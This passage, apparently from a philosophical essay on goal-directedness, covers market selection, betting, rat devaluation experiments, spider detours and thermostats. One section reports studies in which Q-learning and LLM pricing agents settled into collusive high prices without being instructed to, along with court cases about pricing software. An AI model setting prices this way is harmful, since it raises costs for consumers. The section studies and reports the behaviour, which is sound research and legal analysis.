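Alchian thought that real firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a conventional markup on costs, rather than behaving at random. They sometimes innovate by copying badly. In his comparison with biology, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profits to natural selection. If a markup spread because it was profitable, then "firms add the markup in order to make a profit" is true on the ultimate reading, even if the managers' own reasons for adding it are confused.

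The same history doesn't make it true that they add the markup to maximise profit. Selection works on the actions that firms try, and the best one may not be among them. The economics website Econlib says Alchian held that surviving firms came close to maximising profits "by luck or by design", which is a stronger claim than his. This difference may help explain why, as *One analogy can hide another* (2009) observes, both evolutionary economists and defenders of maximisation say Alchian's article supports their view.

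### Friedman's leaves

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, defended the stronger claim, but only as a way of making predictions. He suggested that the leaves on a tree are arranged as if each leaf deliberately sought the most sunlight it could get, given its neighbours' positions, and as if it knew the relevant physics and could move at once to any free position. This hypothesis predicts that leaves will usually be denser on the south side of a tree, but not where something shades that side. Friedman thought we should judge the hypothesis by such predictions, and that the fact that leaves don't seek anything is no objection to it. He gave the same defence of the assumption that firms maximise profit.

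This argument supports only the behavioural reading. Alchian had also written about plants, but he gave the mechanism: plants grow towards the sunny side of a building because the leaves that happen to get more sun grow faster. We can also use the mechanism to predict when the pattern will fail. If someone cuts down the tree next door, real leaves will take a season or more to fill the new patch of light, while leaves that could move would fill it that afternoon.

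Friedman also argued from selection that a firm will prosper and expand when it acts as an informed maximiser would, whether from habit, chance or anything else, and will otherwise tend to lose resources. He used this claim about history to support the behavioural reading. But even a firm that acts as a maximiser would this year will affect the later make-up of its industry only under certain conditions, which the argument leaves out.

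### Routines that last

The economist Sidney Winter set out some of these conditions in the 1960s. Suppose a bakery happens to choose the best price for bread and does well. Its success will make good pricing more common only if it uses the profits to expand and keeps setting prices in the same way. If it picks a new price arbitrarily each year, its growth only means that more bread is sold at whatever price it picks next.

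In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Winter and Richard Nelson gave the role of genes to routines, the settled ways in which a firm sets prices, hires people or decides what to research. Routines last because staff know their jobs and keep doing them, and they spread when successful firms grow or others copy them. This stability lets selection work, but it also makes a firm unlike a maximiser, who would change her behaviour whenever circumstances changed.

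Nelson and Winter added that selection tests a routine only in conditions that have arisen. An airline's plan for a fuel shortage could be terrible and still survive for decades if fuel stayed plentiful. This objection is awkward for Friedman because economists often want to predict how firms will respond to something new, such as a tax that no firm has faced before, and past selection supports the as-if assumption least in those cases.

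### A coin and two traders

Betting is a cleaner example of market selection, because a trader's wealth directly measures her success. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and a bookmaker pays even odds, so a winning stake doubles. One trader always puts 60% of her wealth on heads and 40% on tails. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.8. A second trader always splits his wealth equally, so his wealth never changes.

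The first trader's average growth rate, in logarithms because gains compound, is

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.02

She therefore gains on him by about 2% a round. If they start with equal wealth and 60 of the first 100 tosses are heads, she ends up about 7.5 times as rich as he is.

If the two bet against each other instead of with the bookmaker, their stakes go into a pool, and each toss pays them in proportion to what they staked on the side that came up. The market's probability of heads is the fraction of the pool on heads, which is 0.55 at first. Each toss changes the ratio of their wealth by the same factor as before, so after those 100 tosses she has about 88% of the money and the market's probability is about 0.588. Over time the market's probability moves towards 0.6, and the traders' shares of the wealth change by Bayes's rule, as the shares of types do in an evolving population.

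An outsider could therefore learn the coin's bias from the market even if neither trader represents it. The first trader may have copied her 60/40 split from someone who just liked the number. We could test this by switching to a coin that favours tails. She would eventually change her split if she had been estimating the probability, but would keep it and lose money if she had been following a habit.

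The market's accuracy depends on the rules its traders follow. Suppose the first trader is replaced by one who always splits her wealth 70/30. If she and the 50/50 trader start with equal wealth, the market's probability of heads begins at the correct value, 0.6. But she loses about a quarter of one per cent a round relative to him, so the probability slowly drifts towards 0.5.

A trader who wanted the highest expected profit would do worse still. At the bookmaker's even odds, she would bet everything on heads, because this multiplies her wealth by 1.2 on average, compared with 1.04 for the 60/40 split. She would lose everything on the first tails and has about a 0.6% chance of lasting ten rounds, so selection eliminates the only trader who maximises expected profit.

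The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that, among traders who save at the same rate, the market favours those whose bets give the highest expected logarithmic growth in wealth. A rational trader with a different attitude to risk can lose out to one who follows a cruder rule. In a 2006 paper, they let traders choose how much to save. If traders can buy and sell claims on every possible event and are all equally patient, the market selects those with accurate beliefs, whatever their attitude to risk. If some claims are unavailable, accurate traders may be driven out. For example, someone who is wrongly optimistic about an investment may save more than a better-informed rival and end up with most of the wealth.

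### Programs that learn to charge high prices

Many firms now leave pricing to software, some of which learns by trial and error. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two firms that sell similar products, each with its own pricing program. The programs use a method called Q-learning. Each keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the two firms could have charged in the previous period and a column for every price it could charge next. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit, now and later, from charging that column's price after that row's pair of prices.

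After each period the program updates the cell it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit just earned + *δ* × best estimate in the next row)

*α* sets how fast the program learns, and *δ*, which was 0.95, sets the weight given to later profit. The program picks prices at random at first, then increasingly chooses the price with the highest estimated value.

Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate. They typically took several hundred thousand periods or more to settle into stable behaviour. By then their profits were 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The competitive level is what the firms would earn if they met only once and set prices that neither could gain by changing alone.

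Calvano and colleagues count high prices as collusion only if a scheme of reward and punishment gives each firm a reason to keep its price up. Without such a scheme, the programs may have failed to learn that a lower price would be more profitable. They report that when they forced one program to cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. Programs without memory, which can't punish price cuts, made only modest extra profits. So did programs that gave little weight to future profits, whose gain fell to 16% when *δ* was 0.35.

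On the proximate reading, there is good support for the claim that such a program sets a price in order to earn profit. The numbers in the table are estimates of future profit, they can be wrong, and the program chooses its price by comparing them. It is harder to show that the program cuts its price in order to punish a rival, because no entry in the table represents deterring the rival. On the ultimate reading, that claim could still be true if the program kept this response because earlier price cuts had stopped the rival from undercutting it.

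### Are the price cuts punishments?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same simulated market, then switched off learning and tested how each pair responded to forced price changes. They found the original pattern: a forced price cut led the rival to cut its price in nearly every pair, and cutting for a single period was unprofitable in 92% of them. But the rival nearly always responded in the same way to a forced price *rise*, as Epivent and Lambin had already found. It is strange to punish a competitor for charging more, but this alone doesn't refute the idea of punishment, because a rule that enforces an agreed price might respond to any departure from it.

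They also matched each program with a scripted opponent that would keep its price high until undercut and then charge the competitive price permanently. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut it, and they never returned to high prices. When they paired programs from different training runs, prices fell from about 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to about 13%. Whatever keeps prices high is specific to programs that trained together, so a program can't carry it into a new market.

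The return to high prices has a simple explanation. Once learning stops, the last two prices completely determine the next two, so prices must eventually settle into a repeating pattern. In 89% of pairs, all 225 starting points led to the same pattern, so prices in those pairs would have returned to it after any disturbance, no matter who caused it or why.

The most serious result from Lopes de Moraes and De Losso is that in all but one pair, at least one program could have earned more by behaving differently. They calculated the best possible plan against each program's fixed behaviour, and found that it would have raised the other program's profit by 17.5% on average. By contrast, Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their sessions both programs were playing a best response in the situations they reached, and that the programs could be exploited very little.

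Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier test considered only one-step departures. They may be right, but Calvano and colleagues describe comparing against the best response to the rival's final strategy, which sounds like the later test, so the disagreement isn't fully resolved. Longer training explains part of the disagreement. In five pairs trained until their behaviour was stable, as in the original experiment, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%.

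These results count against the punishment claim on the behavioural reading, because an agent trying to deter its rival would not leave the rival such a profitable way to deviate. The training process also gives some reason to doubt the ultimate reading. Calvano and colleagues estimate that random experiments updated each cell about 20 times, but most of those experiments must have come early, when the rival was also pricing largely at random. The program could not learn from them that price cuts deter a rival, because the rival's prices did not yet respond to price cuts.

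High prices can also arise when punishment is impossible. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a comparison of programs that have no memory of past prices. Those that learned what every price would have earned ended up charging competitive prices, while those that learned only from the price they had charged made statistical mistakes and ended up charging more. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Eschenbaum and colleagues found that programs which could see only their own last price kept prices high even with unfamiliar partners. These programs couldn't have been retaliating against a rival's price cut, because they couldn't see the rival's price.

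Language models raise the question differently because they can write out reasons for a price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that Fish and colleagues asked whether such models reason about the risk of price wars and whether they react to competitors' past prices. Fish and colleagues found that concern about price wars contributed to high prices. This finding is closer to what the proximate reading requires than a table of estimated profits is. But a written worry is evidence of a represented goal only if changing the worry would change the price the model charges.

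### What the courts look for

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, restated that an agreement requires the firms to have had a "unity of purpose", a "meeting of minds" or something similar. The court was referring to a purpose that several firms share, whereas Okasha uses "unity of purpose" to describe the traits of one organism.

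Guests sued a group of Atlantic City casino-hotels that used the same pricing software, Rainmaker. They alleged that each hotel supplied private data on its prices and occupancy, that the software used all the hotels' data to recommend room rates, and that the hotels accepted about 90% of the recommendations. Between 2017 and 2019, according to the complaint, the hotels' room revenue rose about 22% while occupancy fell 8%. A lower court dismissed the case, but on 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit allowed it to proceed. In 2025 another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels and software from the same company.

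The main difference was in what the guests alleged. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners* describes an emerging consensus that such a case can go forward if the software pools competitors' private data to recommend prices, but not if the firms merely use the same software. Pooling matters partly because it suggests what the people involved knew and intended. Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas* explains that the court thought the complaint adequately alleged that each hotel understood where the recommendations came from and was committed to a common plan. The court made no finding about how the software works.

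These cases apply the proximate reading to managers, who can represent a common plan. Two shops that independently install Q-learning programs are harder to deal with. Their prices may rise without any manager having had a plan, and nothing in either program's table represents one. A law that requires a meeting of minds seems not to cover these shops, although their customers pay as much as they would to a cartel.

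A court could instead ask whether the programs behave like a cartel, which is the behavioural reading. American courts refuse to infer an agreement from parallel prices alone, since each firm may have its own reasons for changing prices when the others do. They look for additional evidence, such as conduct that would be against a firm's interests in a competitive market. That evidence is sensible for firms that are good at pursuing their interests, but the simulated programs routinely missed a more profitable plan without any agreement to explain it. A court relying on it might therefore mistake poor learning for a conspiracy.

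The ultimate reading would focus on why a firm keeps its software. Suppose a retailer tries five pricing programs and keeps the most profitable, which made its money by keeping prices high alongside a competitor's program. The retailer has selected the program for keeping prices high, even if it never asked how the program made the money. Legislators could make firms responsible for choosing software in this way, but they would be punishing firms for carelessness about the software's effects rather than for an agreement.

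Regulators could also avoid the question of purpose by restricting the data that software uses or by auditing its results. PYMNTS's *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing* suggests that the US Justice Department's settlements over RealPage, a program for setting rents, treat training a model on competitors' data differently from using that data to recommend prices. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* notes that an auditor who doesn't know the sellers' costs can mistake high prices for the competitive prices of sellers with higher costs.

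The choice of reading also affects the remedy. If programs kept prices high by threatening each other, a regulator would want to find and remove the threats. If high prices depend on two particular programs having learned together, separating them should lower prices, at least for a while. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, re-matching programs that could still learn cut the profit gain from 85% to about 20%, but further learning partly restored it. Fines can't deter a program that doesn't represent being fined, though they may influence the people who decide whether to use it.

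## Rats pressing a lever for food they no longer want

Animals, like pricing programs, learn by trial and error. When a hungry rat presses a lever and gets a food pellet, it soon learns to press steadily. It seems to press in order to get the food. Psychologists can test whether a representation of the food guides the pressing by making the food unappealing to the rat and seeing whether it keeps pressing.

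### Selection within one lifetime

In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when they pulled a loop or stepped on a pedal. A cat would claw and bite at everything until it made the right movement by accident. Over repeated trials, the cat stopped making the useless movements and escaped sooner. Thorndike summed this up in his law of effect, under which an action followed by satisfaction becomes more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur there.

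B. F. Skinner's *Selection by Consequences* (1981) treats reinforcement as a process related to natural selection. A single animal's actions vary, and reward makes some of them more common. The ultimate reading applies directly to reinforcement, over days instead of generations. On this reading, "the rat presses the lever in order to get food" is true if the rat presses because its earlier presses brought food.

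That condition would fail if the behaviourist John B. Watson's theory of learning, which left out reward, were right. According to a textbook chapter, *The Basic Findings In Instrumental/Operant Conditioning*, he held that a response becomes more strongly tied to a stimulus each time the animal makes it, and that recent responses have an advantage. The rat would then press because it had pressed often and recently, and getting food would no more be the function of pressing than making the lever click. But when experimenters stop delivering pellets, pressing fades (psychologists call this extinction), even though the rat has just been practising it.

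Reinforcement can also select for something different from what natural selection favoured. Sheffield and Roby showed in 1950 that hungry rats will learn tasks to get water sweetened with saccharin, which doesn't nourish them. Sweetness presumably became rewarding because it led ancestral rats to nourishing food. But these rats act to get a sweet taste, since their actions never brought them nourishment.

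On Thorndike's account, reward strengthens a connection between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, and afterwards the sight alone sets off the movement. A rat that learned only in this way would, on the ultimate reading, press in order to get food, even though it didn't represent food at all. Skinner thought that selection by consequences made it unnecessary to explain behaviour by purposes. Such selection does explain why pressing became common, but rats that learned to press through reinforcement could also have come to represent what pressing brings.

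### Poisoned pellets

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated these possibilities. Hungry rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind whether they pressed or not. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in a second. The experimenters then gave half the rats an aversion to the earned food and the other half an aversion to the free food, by making them ill after they ate it. According to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), the earned food was sucrose pellets, and an injection of lithium chloride caused the illness.

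Finally, the rats got the lever back, but pressing it now produced nothing. In both experiments, rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

Withholding the food during the test is essential. If presses had still produced pellets, the rats could have learned by ordinary reinforcement that pressing now led to something nasty. Instead, no press had ever produced a nasty pellet. The illness came when the lever was out of reach, so it couldn't have weakened a connection between the lever and pressing. The control group had also been ill, which rules out a general loss of appetite or energy. The rats must have learned that pressing brings that particular food and combined this with how they now felt about it.

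This is good evidence for the proximate reading. The rat has some inner state that stands for the food and guides its pressing according to how much the rat values the food. The state can also be wrong, as it was during the test, when the rats held back from a lever that would have brought no pellets anyway.

Christopher Adams followed this up in 1982 by varying the amount of training. Rats that had earned about 100 pellets before the poisoning pressed less afterwards, as in the earlier study. Rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats whose food was still good, even though they too had learned to reject the pellets. Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it changes with the value of its outcome, and a habit if it doesn't. People show a similar habit when they set off for their old office on the first morning of a new job.

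All of these rats pressed because earlier presses had brought food. That history makes the ultimate reading true, and it came before the poisoning, so nothing the rats did in the test could show that reading to be false. As an account of their pressing, the proximate reading is true of the lightly trained rats and apparently false of the heavily trained ones, though a heavily trained rat may still represent the pellets when it sniffs them and turns away. Testers can use the same method on anything that has learned its behaviour, including a trained neural network, if they can change the value of the outcome without retraining the system.

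### A rat has to taste it again

A rat may keep pressing for reasons other than habit. In further experiments, Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats in a single session to press for sugar solution, then immediately made them ill once. The rats pressed less at the next opportunity only if they had tasted the sugar again in the meantime and found that it now disgusted them. If the sugar had simply become a sign of coming illness, they should have pressed less even without tasting it again.

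Robert Rescorla then reported that his rats responded less even without tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the results differed because of how close each response was to the reward. Their rats had to press a lever and then push open a panel to reach the sugar, while Rescorla's had no panel to push. To test this explanation, they trained rats to get sugar by pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, or the reverse. After a single bout of illness, the rats performed the second action less often but the first as often as before. Tasting the sugar again reduced the first action but did not affect the second.

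They concluded that two processes control the rats' behaviour. The action just before the reward depends on an association between the surroundings and the sugar, which illness alters at once. The earlier action depends on how good the rat last found the sugar to be. A rat that has been ill but hasn't tasted the sugar since therefore goes on working for something it would now spit out. Its goal still guides what it does, but its estimate of the goal's worth is out of date. Adams and Dickinson's rats had several bouts of eating and illness, so they had plenty of chances to find out that they no longer liked the sugar.

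### Dickinson's two criteria

Dickinson later turned this method into a definition, which Okasha discusses. An action is goal-directed if it meets two conditions:

- **The goal criterion.** The animal's action must depend on whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal. Devaluing the food tests this.
- **The instrumental criterion.** The action must depend on the causal link between doing it and getting the outcome. If food that used to follow one action starts to follow another, the animal must be able to learn this.

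An experimenter can test the second condition by breaking the link between pressing and food, for instance by delivering food as often when the rat doesn't press as when it does. The food is as good as before, but pressing no longer makes it more likely to arrive. Dickinson argues that rats meet both conditions.

A rat can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which rats with damage to hippocampal structures in the brain no longer responded when the link between their action and the food was broken, but still responded when the food's value changed. Such a rat seems to have a goal, though it is poor at noticing that its action has stopped serving that goal.

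Okasha, along with Peter Carruthers, Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, thinks the instrumental criterion is too strict. An animal needs to learn about causes to reason "if I did this, I would get that", but he thinks an animal that can't reason this way could still act on simpler states resembling beliefs and desires. Wayne Hershberger's experiment with chicks (1986) is a useful test of this complaint. He made a food cup move in the same direction as the chick, twice as fast. The cup receded when a chick ran towards it and caught up when the chick walked away. The chicks kept running at the food and largely failed to learn to walk away, so they fail the instrumental criterion. They may have been drawn to the sight of food regardless of the results, or they may have wanted the food and had only one inherited idea of how to get it.

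Okasha's complaint seems right about learning but not about the link between representation and action. If a representation of food only made a rat more restless, and so made it hit the lever more often, we wouldn't say that it pressed to get food. The representation has to be linked to the action as a way of getting the outcome. But that link could be inborn. A plover might represent the intruder being gone and use its display to bring this about, even if it could never learn to use a different means. When Ristau compared intruders who followed the bird with intruders who didn't, she was varying whether the display was working, which is closer to the instrumental criterion than to the other criterion.

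In place of the second criterion, Okasha suggests that behaviour is goal-directed when it is so flexible, complex and intelligent-seeming that it can't feasibly be explained without beliefs and desires. He admits this is vaguer. It also makes the verdict depend on which other explanations people have thought of, whereas the result of a devaluation experiment can contradict what the experimenter expected.

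Okasha also mentions the ethologist David McFarland's far more sceptical view that even human behaviour isn't goal-directed, and that natural selection has led us to believe falsely that it is. Okasha reads McFarland as holding this view because he didn't believe in mental representation at all. The devaluation results are hard to explain on this view, because something in the lightly trained rat has to connect the lever with a food that made the rat ill elsewhere.

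### Does practice make a habit?

Studies disagree on whether extensive training turns goal-directed action into habit, although textbooks often present the change as a simple effect of practice. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) describes a long series of studies that replicated Adams's finding in animals, but other studies did not. A 1985 paper by Rescorla and Colwill, *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*, found what its title states. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed much less when they had just been given alcohol, although individual rats varied.

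Dickinson argued in 1985 that a rat learns that pressing causes food by noticing that it gets more food when it presses more. Once it presses at a high, steady rate, it no longer finds out what happens when it presses less, and its learned connection between pressing and food lapses. He attributed habits to this lapse rather than to the amount of training, and supported this with evidence that even brief training can produce habits if the rate of pressing has little effect on the rate of reward.

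Details of the training make a large difference. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* reports rats that stayed sensitive to devaluation when food became available about every 90 seconds, but not when it became available about every 15. The 15-second schedule also gave them more food in total, so the rate was not the only difference. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever slid into the chamber at the start of each trial, giving the rats a clear cue. They were sensitive to devaluation after one session but quickly became insensitive with further training. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes rats whose pressing was insensitive from the start. So an experimenter can't infer whether a rat has a goal from how long it has practised.

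The evidence from people is weaker still. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and two colleagues trained only 31 people to press keys for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were sick of it. People with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while people with three days of training went on pressing. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failures to produce habits by extra training, two of them with Tricomi's task. In another of the five, 74 students responded to signals by pressing foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist. Students who had practised 33 times with each signal were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist than students who had practised twice.

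Two later groups also failed to reproduce Tricomi's result. Most of their participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack however long they had trained, so both groups suggested that one day of training was already enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer a simpler explanation. People who are full can still want crisps for later, want to do well in the experiment, or be bored. Their pressing would then be goal-directed, and the experimenters would have been wrong about the goal.

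They replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that earned money, and after training told the students that one of the two would now cost money. The 107 students pressed far less for the costly item whether they had trained for one day or three. A statistical analysis still identified 36 students who had adjusted less than the rest, but these were 24 of the 55 who trained for one day and only 12 of the 52 who trained for three, the opposite of what habit theory predicts. Students who rated the costly item as more pleasant also tended to adjust less. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same link, though weaker, when they reanalysed the data from the two snack studies.

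This seems the better explanation, and it shows a limit of the method. Devaluation tests only whether a particular outcome is the goal, so someone who keeps pressing may have a different goal or no goal. To call the pressing a habit, an experimenter needs separate evidence that the person no longer wants anything the pressing brings.

Tests that break the link between action and outcome have not found habits in people either. Molinero and colleagues had 50 students press a key in response to shapes on a screen, in two-minute blocks. During training, each second with a press had a 60% chance of a reward and each second without one had none. In the test, a press still had a 60% chance, but a second without one now had a 90% chance, so a student could expect 72 rewards in a block by pressing every second and 108 by never pressing. Students cut their responses from about 0.9 a second to under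 0.4. The drop was equal for a shape they had practised in 24 blocks and one they had practised in 6. Two further experiments also found no effect of extra practice.

Their result is weaker evidence about representations than Adams and Dickinson's. Rewards kept arriving during the test, so reinforcement alone could have taught the students to stop. Still, most of them seemed to know what had changed. On average they judged that their responses now prevented rewards, though individual judgements varied widely.

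People do have habits, but *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* suggests that laboratory training may be too short to create them, since everyday habits can take weeks or months to form. In its experiments, repetition made responses feel more automatic without making people less sensitive to the outcome. Another possibility is that people can usually suppress a habit if they have time. Participants gave the old, practised response when Hardwick and colleagues forced them to respond very quickly, but responded correctly when they had longer to prepare. The proximate reading can therefore be true of an action when a person has time to prepare it and false of the same movement made in a hurry.

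### Portia's detours

Okasha denies that the hunting spider *Portia* plans its detours, and attributes them to a rule of thumb about horizontal lines. The evidence for a simple visual rule is good. In studies by Michael Tarsitano and his colleagues, spiders on a raised perch looked along the horizontal parts of possible routes and tended to turn back when they came to a gap. A spider that scans this way will end up facing a route that connects with the prey, without needing to picture the whole journey.

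Later experiments make it doubtful that this is all the spider does. Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson, in *The Execution of Planned Detours by Spider-Eating Predators* (2016), tested 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders. Each spider started on top of a tower from which it could see two boxes, one of them containing prey. The platform below was surrounded by water, which these spiders avoid, so the only dry way to a box was along one of two roundabout walkways. A spider couldn't see the prey after leaving the tower, and it sometimes had to pass the wrong walkway to reach the right one. Spiders of every species chose the right walkway more often than the wrong one.

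A rule based only on what the spider can see at each moment doesn't explain this, because the spider made its choice when the prey was out of sight. It must have kept some record from the tower. Cross and Jackson call this genuine planning, but the record might be as simple as "the walkway on the left", and the spider might have arrived at it by scanning for unbroken lines. The visual rule and the memory are compatible, so Tarsitano's results are not evidence against a plan. Okasha seems too confident in claiming that none exists.

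In a 2017 study, Cross and Jackson changed the number of prey while the spider *Portia africana* was on its way to them. Spiders that had seen one prey item and found two, or the reverse, behaved differently from spiders that found what they had seen before. Changing the size or arrangement of the prey had no clear effect. The spider apparently carries a record of the prey that can be wrong.

That is a representation of the prey, but it isn't yet evidence that the representation guides the detour, because the spiders' behaviour differed when they saw the prey again, after the walk. Neither experiment changed the prey's value to the spider after it had chosen its route. Suppose a spider looked over the route to one kind of prey, then learned somewhere else that this kind tastes foul. If it stayed on its tower when next free to set off, while a spider averse to some other prey made the usual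 detour, it would have done what Adams and Dickinson's lightly trained rats did.

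## Thermostats, marbles and formal tests of goal-directedness

Adams and Dickinson could find out what a rat was pressing a lever for because illness can put a rat off its food. There is no equivalent way to make a thermostat averse to warmth, but engineers still say that it tries to keep a room at 20°C. On the behavioural reading, whether this is true depends only on the pattern of the thermostat's behaviour, and it is hard to say which patterns count as trying.

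### Feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed that behaviour is teleological when negative feedback controls it. In negative feedback, the gap between a system's present state and its goal changes the system's behaviour in a way that tends to close the gap. A homing torpedo steers left when its target is to the left. A thermostat turns the heater on when the room is colder than the setting, and off when the room is warmer. The switch responds to the room's present temperature, so the explanation doesn't require a future state to cause present behaviour.

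The philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for marks of goal-directedness that an observer could check. Okasha describes two, plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic if it can reach its goal by different routes and from different starting points, and persistent if it adjusts itself to stay on course when disturbed. Nagel's example was the human body, which keeps the water content of the blood at about 90%. He preferred these marks to Mayr's evolved program because nobody can see the program when judging whether a process has a goal. Okasha replies that Nagel has confused how we find out that something has a goal with what it is to have one, which are as different as recognising gold by its colour and knowing what makes it gold.

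A thermostat has both marks of goal-directedness. It brings the room to 20°C from 5°C or from 15°C, and it runs the heater for longer if someone opens a window. A marble in a bowl seems to have them too, since it settles at the bottom from any point on the side and rolls back if nudged. Nagel didn't want to count the marble, so he added a third condition, orthogonality, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. It requires, roughly, that the variables involved can vary independently. A room can be cold while the heater is off, so linking the two takes a special arrangement, whereas the force on a marble follows directly from the slope beneath it. However, once the thermostat is installed, the position of its switch also follows from the temperature by ordinary physics. Whether a system meets the condition therefore depends on which facts we treat as fixed, since the bowl could also have been made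 a different shape.

A salmon whose home stream has dried up raises a different problem. We would say that it is trying to get home as it swims upriver, but feedback requires something to indicate how far the salmon is from its goal, and the stream no longer exists. A defender of the feedback account could appeal to what the salmon would have done if the stream had still been there. Okasha allows that this may help, but thinks it better to appeal directly to something inside the salmon. Considering hypothetical behaviour also introduces other candidates for the goal. If salmon find their way by smell, this one might also swim up a strange stream that somebody had scented to match, so its behaviour fits "reach that smell" as well as "reach home".

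Okasha concludes that a process's behaviour is consistent with many different goals, and that no version of Nagel's approach has dealt with all these cases at once. He adds that people often change their minds or give up when something gets in their way. People clearly have goals, so persistence can't be what makes their behaviour goal-directed.

The thermostat's behaviour fits several goals, such as keeping the room at 20°C and keeping its sensor at 20°C. A candle under the sensor would distinguish them, because the heater would stay off while the room went cold. But even a complete record of behaviour would not settle whether the proximate reading is correct. One room could have an electronic thermostat that stores the number 20 and compares it with the sensor's reading. Another could have wall panels containing wax that melts at 20°C, absorbing heat as the room warms and releasing it as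 the room cools. Both rooms would stay near 20°C. The stored number is at least a candidate for a representation of the goal, but the wax contains nothing that could represent it.

### Water running downhill

The philosopher John Searle thought as-if intentionality was not a kind of intentionality. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he contrasted a thirsty person with a lawn that we call thirsty because it needs watering. Water running down a hill behaves as if it were trying to reach the bottom and cleverly finding the easiest way round the rocks. If behaving this way were enough for having a goal, he argued, water would want to run downhill, and we would have to say that everything has a mind.

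Dennett had already considered a similar objection in *True Believers* (1981). His example was a lectern, which we could describe as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This predicts that the lectern won't move, but we knew that already. Dennett thinks we should ascribe beliefs and desires only where this lets us predict things we couldn't otherwise predict in practice. Water fails this test because we can already predict where it will go from the slope of the ground.

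Water doesn't consistently behave as if it wanted to reach the bottom. If it runs into a hollow halfway down, it stays there, although an agent with that goal would climb the few centimetres to the rim. A dent in the side of the bowl would trap the marble in the same way. Saying that water wants only to move downhill at each moment would avoid this problem, but it would just restate what the water does.

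Dennett is more generous to thermostats and is willing to credit a simple one with a few beliefs, though the same mechanism could do many jobs besides controlling a room's heating. As we gave it more senses and more ways of acting, its inner states would fit fewer situations, and it would become more natural to say what those states were about. He thinks an inner state counts as a representation because of its role in regulating the behaviour of something that we can already predict from the intentional stance.

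This answers Searle on water but doesn't fully settle the case of thermostats. We can predict a thermostat's behaviour perfectly well by saying that its switch closes below 20°C, so by Dennett's own test we have little reason to mention its beliefs. To apply the test to harder cases, we would need a way to measure how much attributing a goal improves our predictions.

### Interpretations that fit everything

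One line of mathematical work is about which systems we can consistently interpret as having goals. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The theorist invents a world for the system, which needn't resemble the real one, and an event that counts as success there. If no other behaviour would make success more likely in that world, the theorist may interpret the system as believing that it lives there and aiming at that success.

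McGregor and colleagues prove that every system passes this test. If a system never acts at random, the theorist can invent a world where any departure from its actual behaviour makes success impossible. The theorist would then treat a thermostat as believing that a single unnecessary minute of heating would make success impossible. A system that acts at random also passes, for instance in a world where every action is equally good. In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they question whether this kind of behavioural test could distinguish agents from non-agents, even in principle.

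They also work out how the attributed beliefs should change over time, and find that the beliefs depend on the goal. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a system has already succeeded, but it can't tell. If it has, action A would bring a second success, and if it hasn't, action B would bring the first. Only one success counts, so A leaves the chance at 90% while B raises it to 100%. The system should choose B, and an observer could consistently interpret it as believing that it hasn't succeeded.

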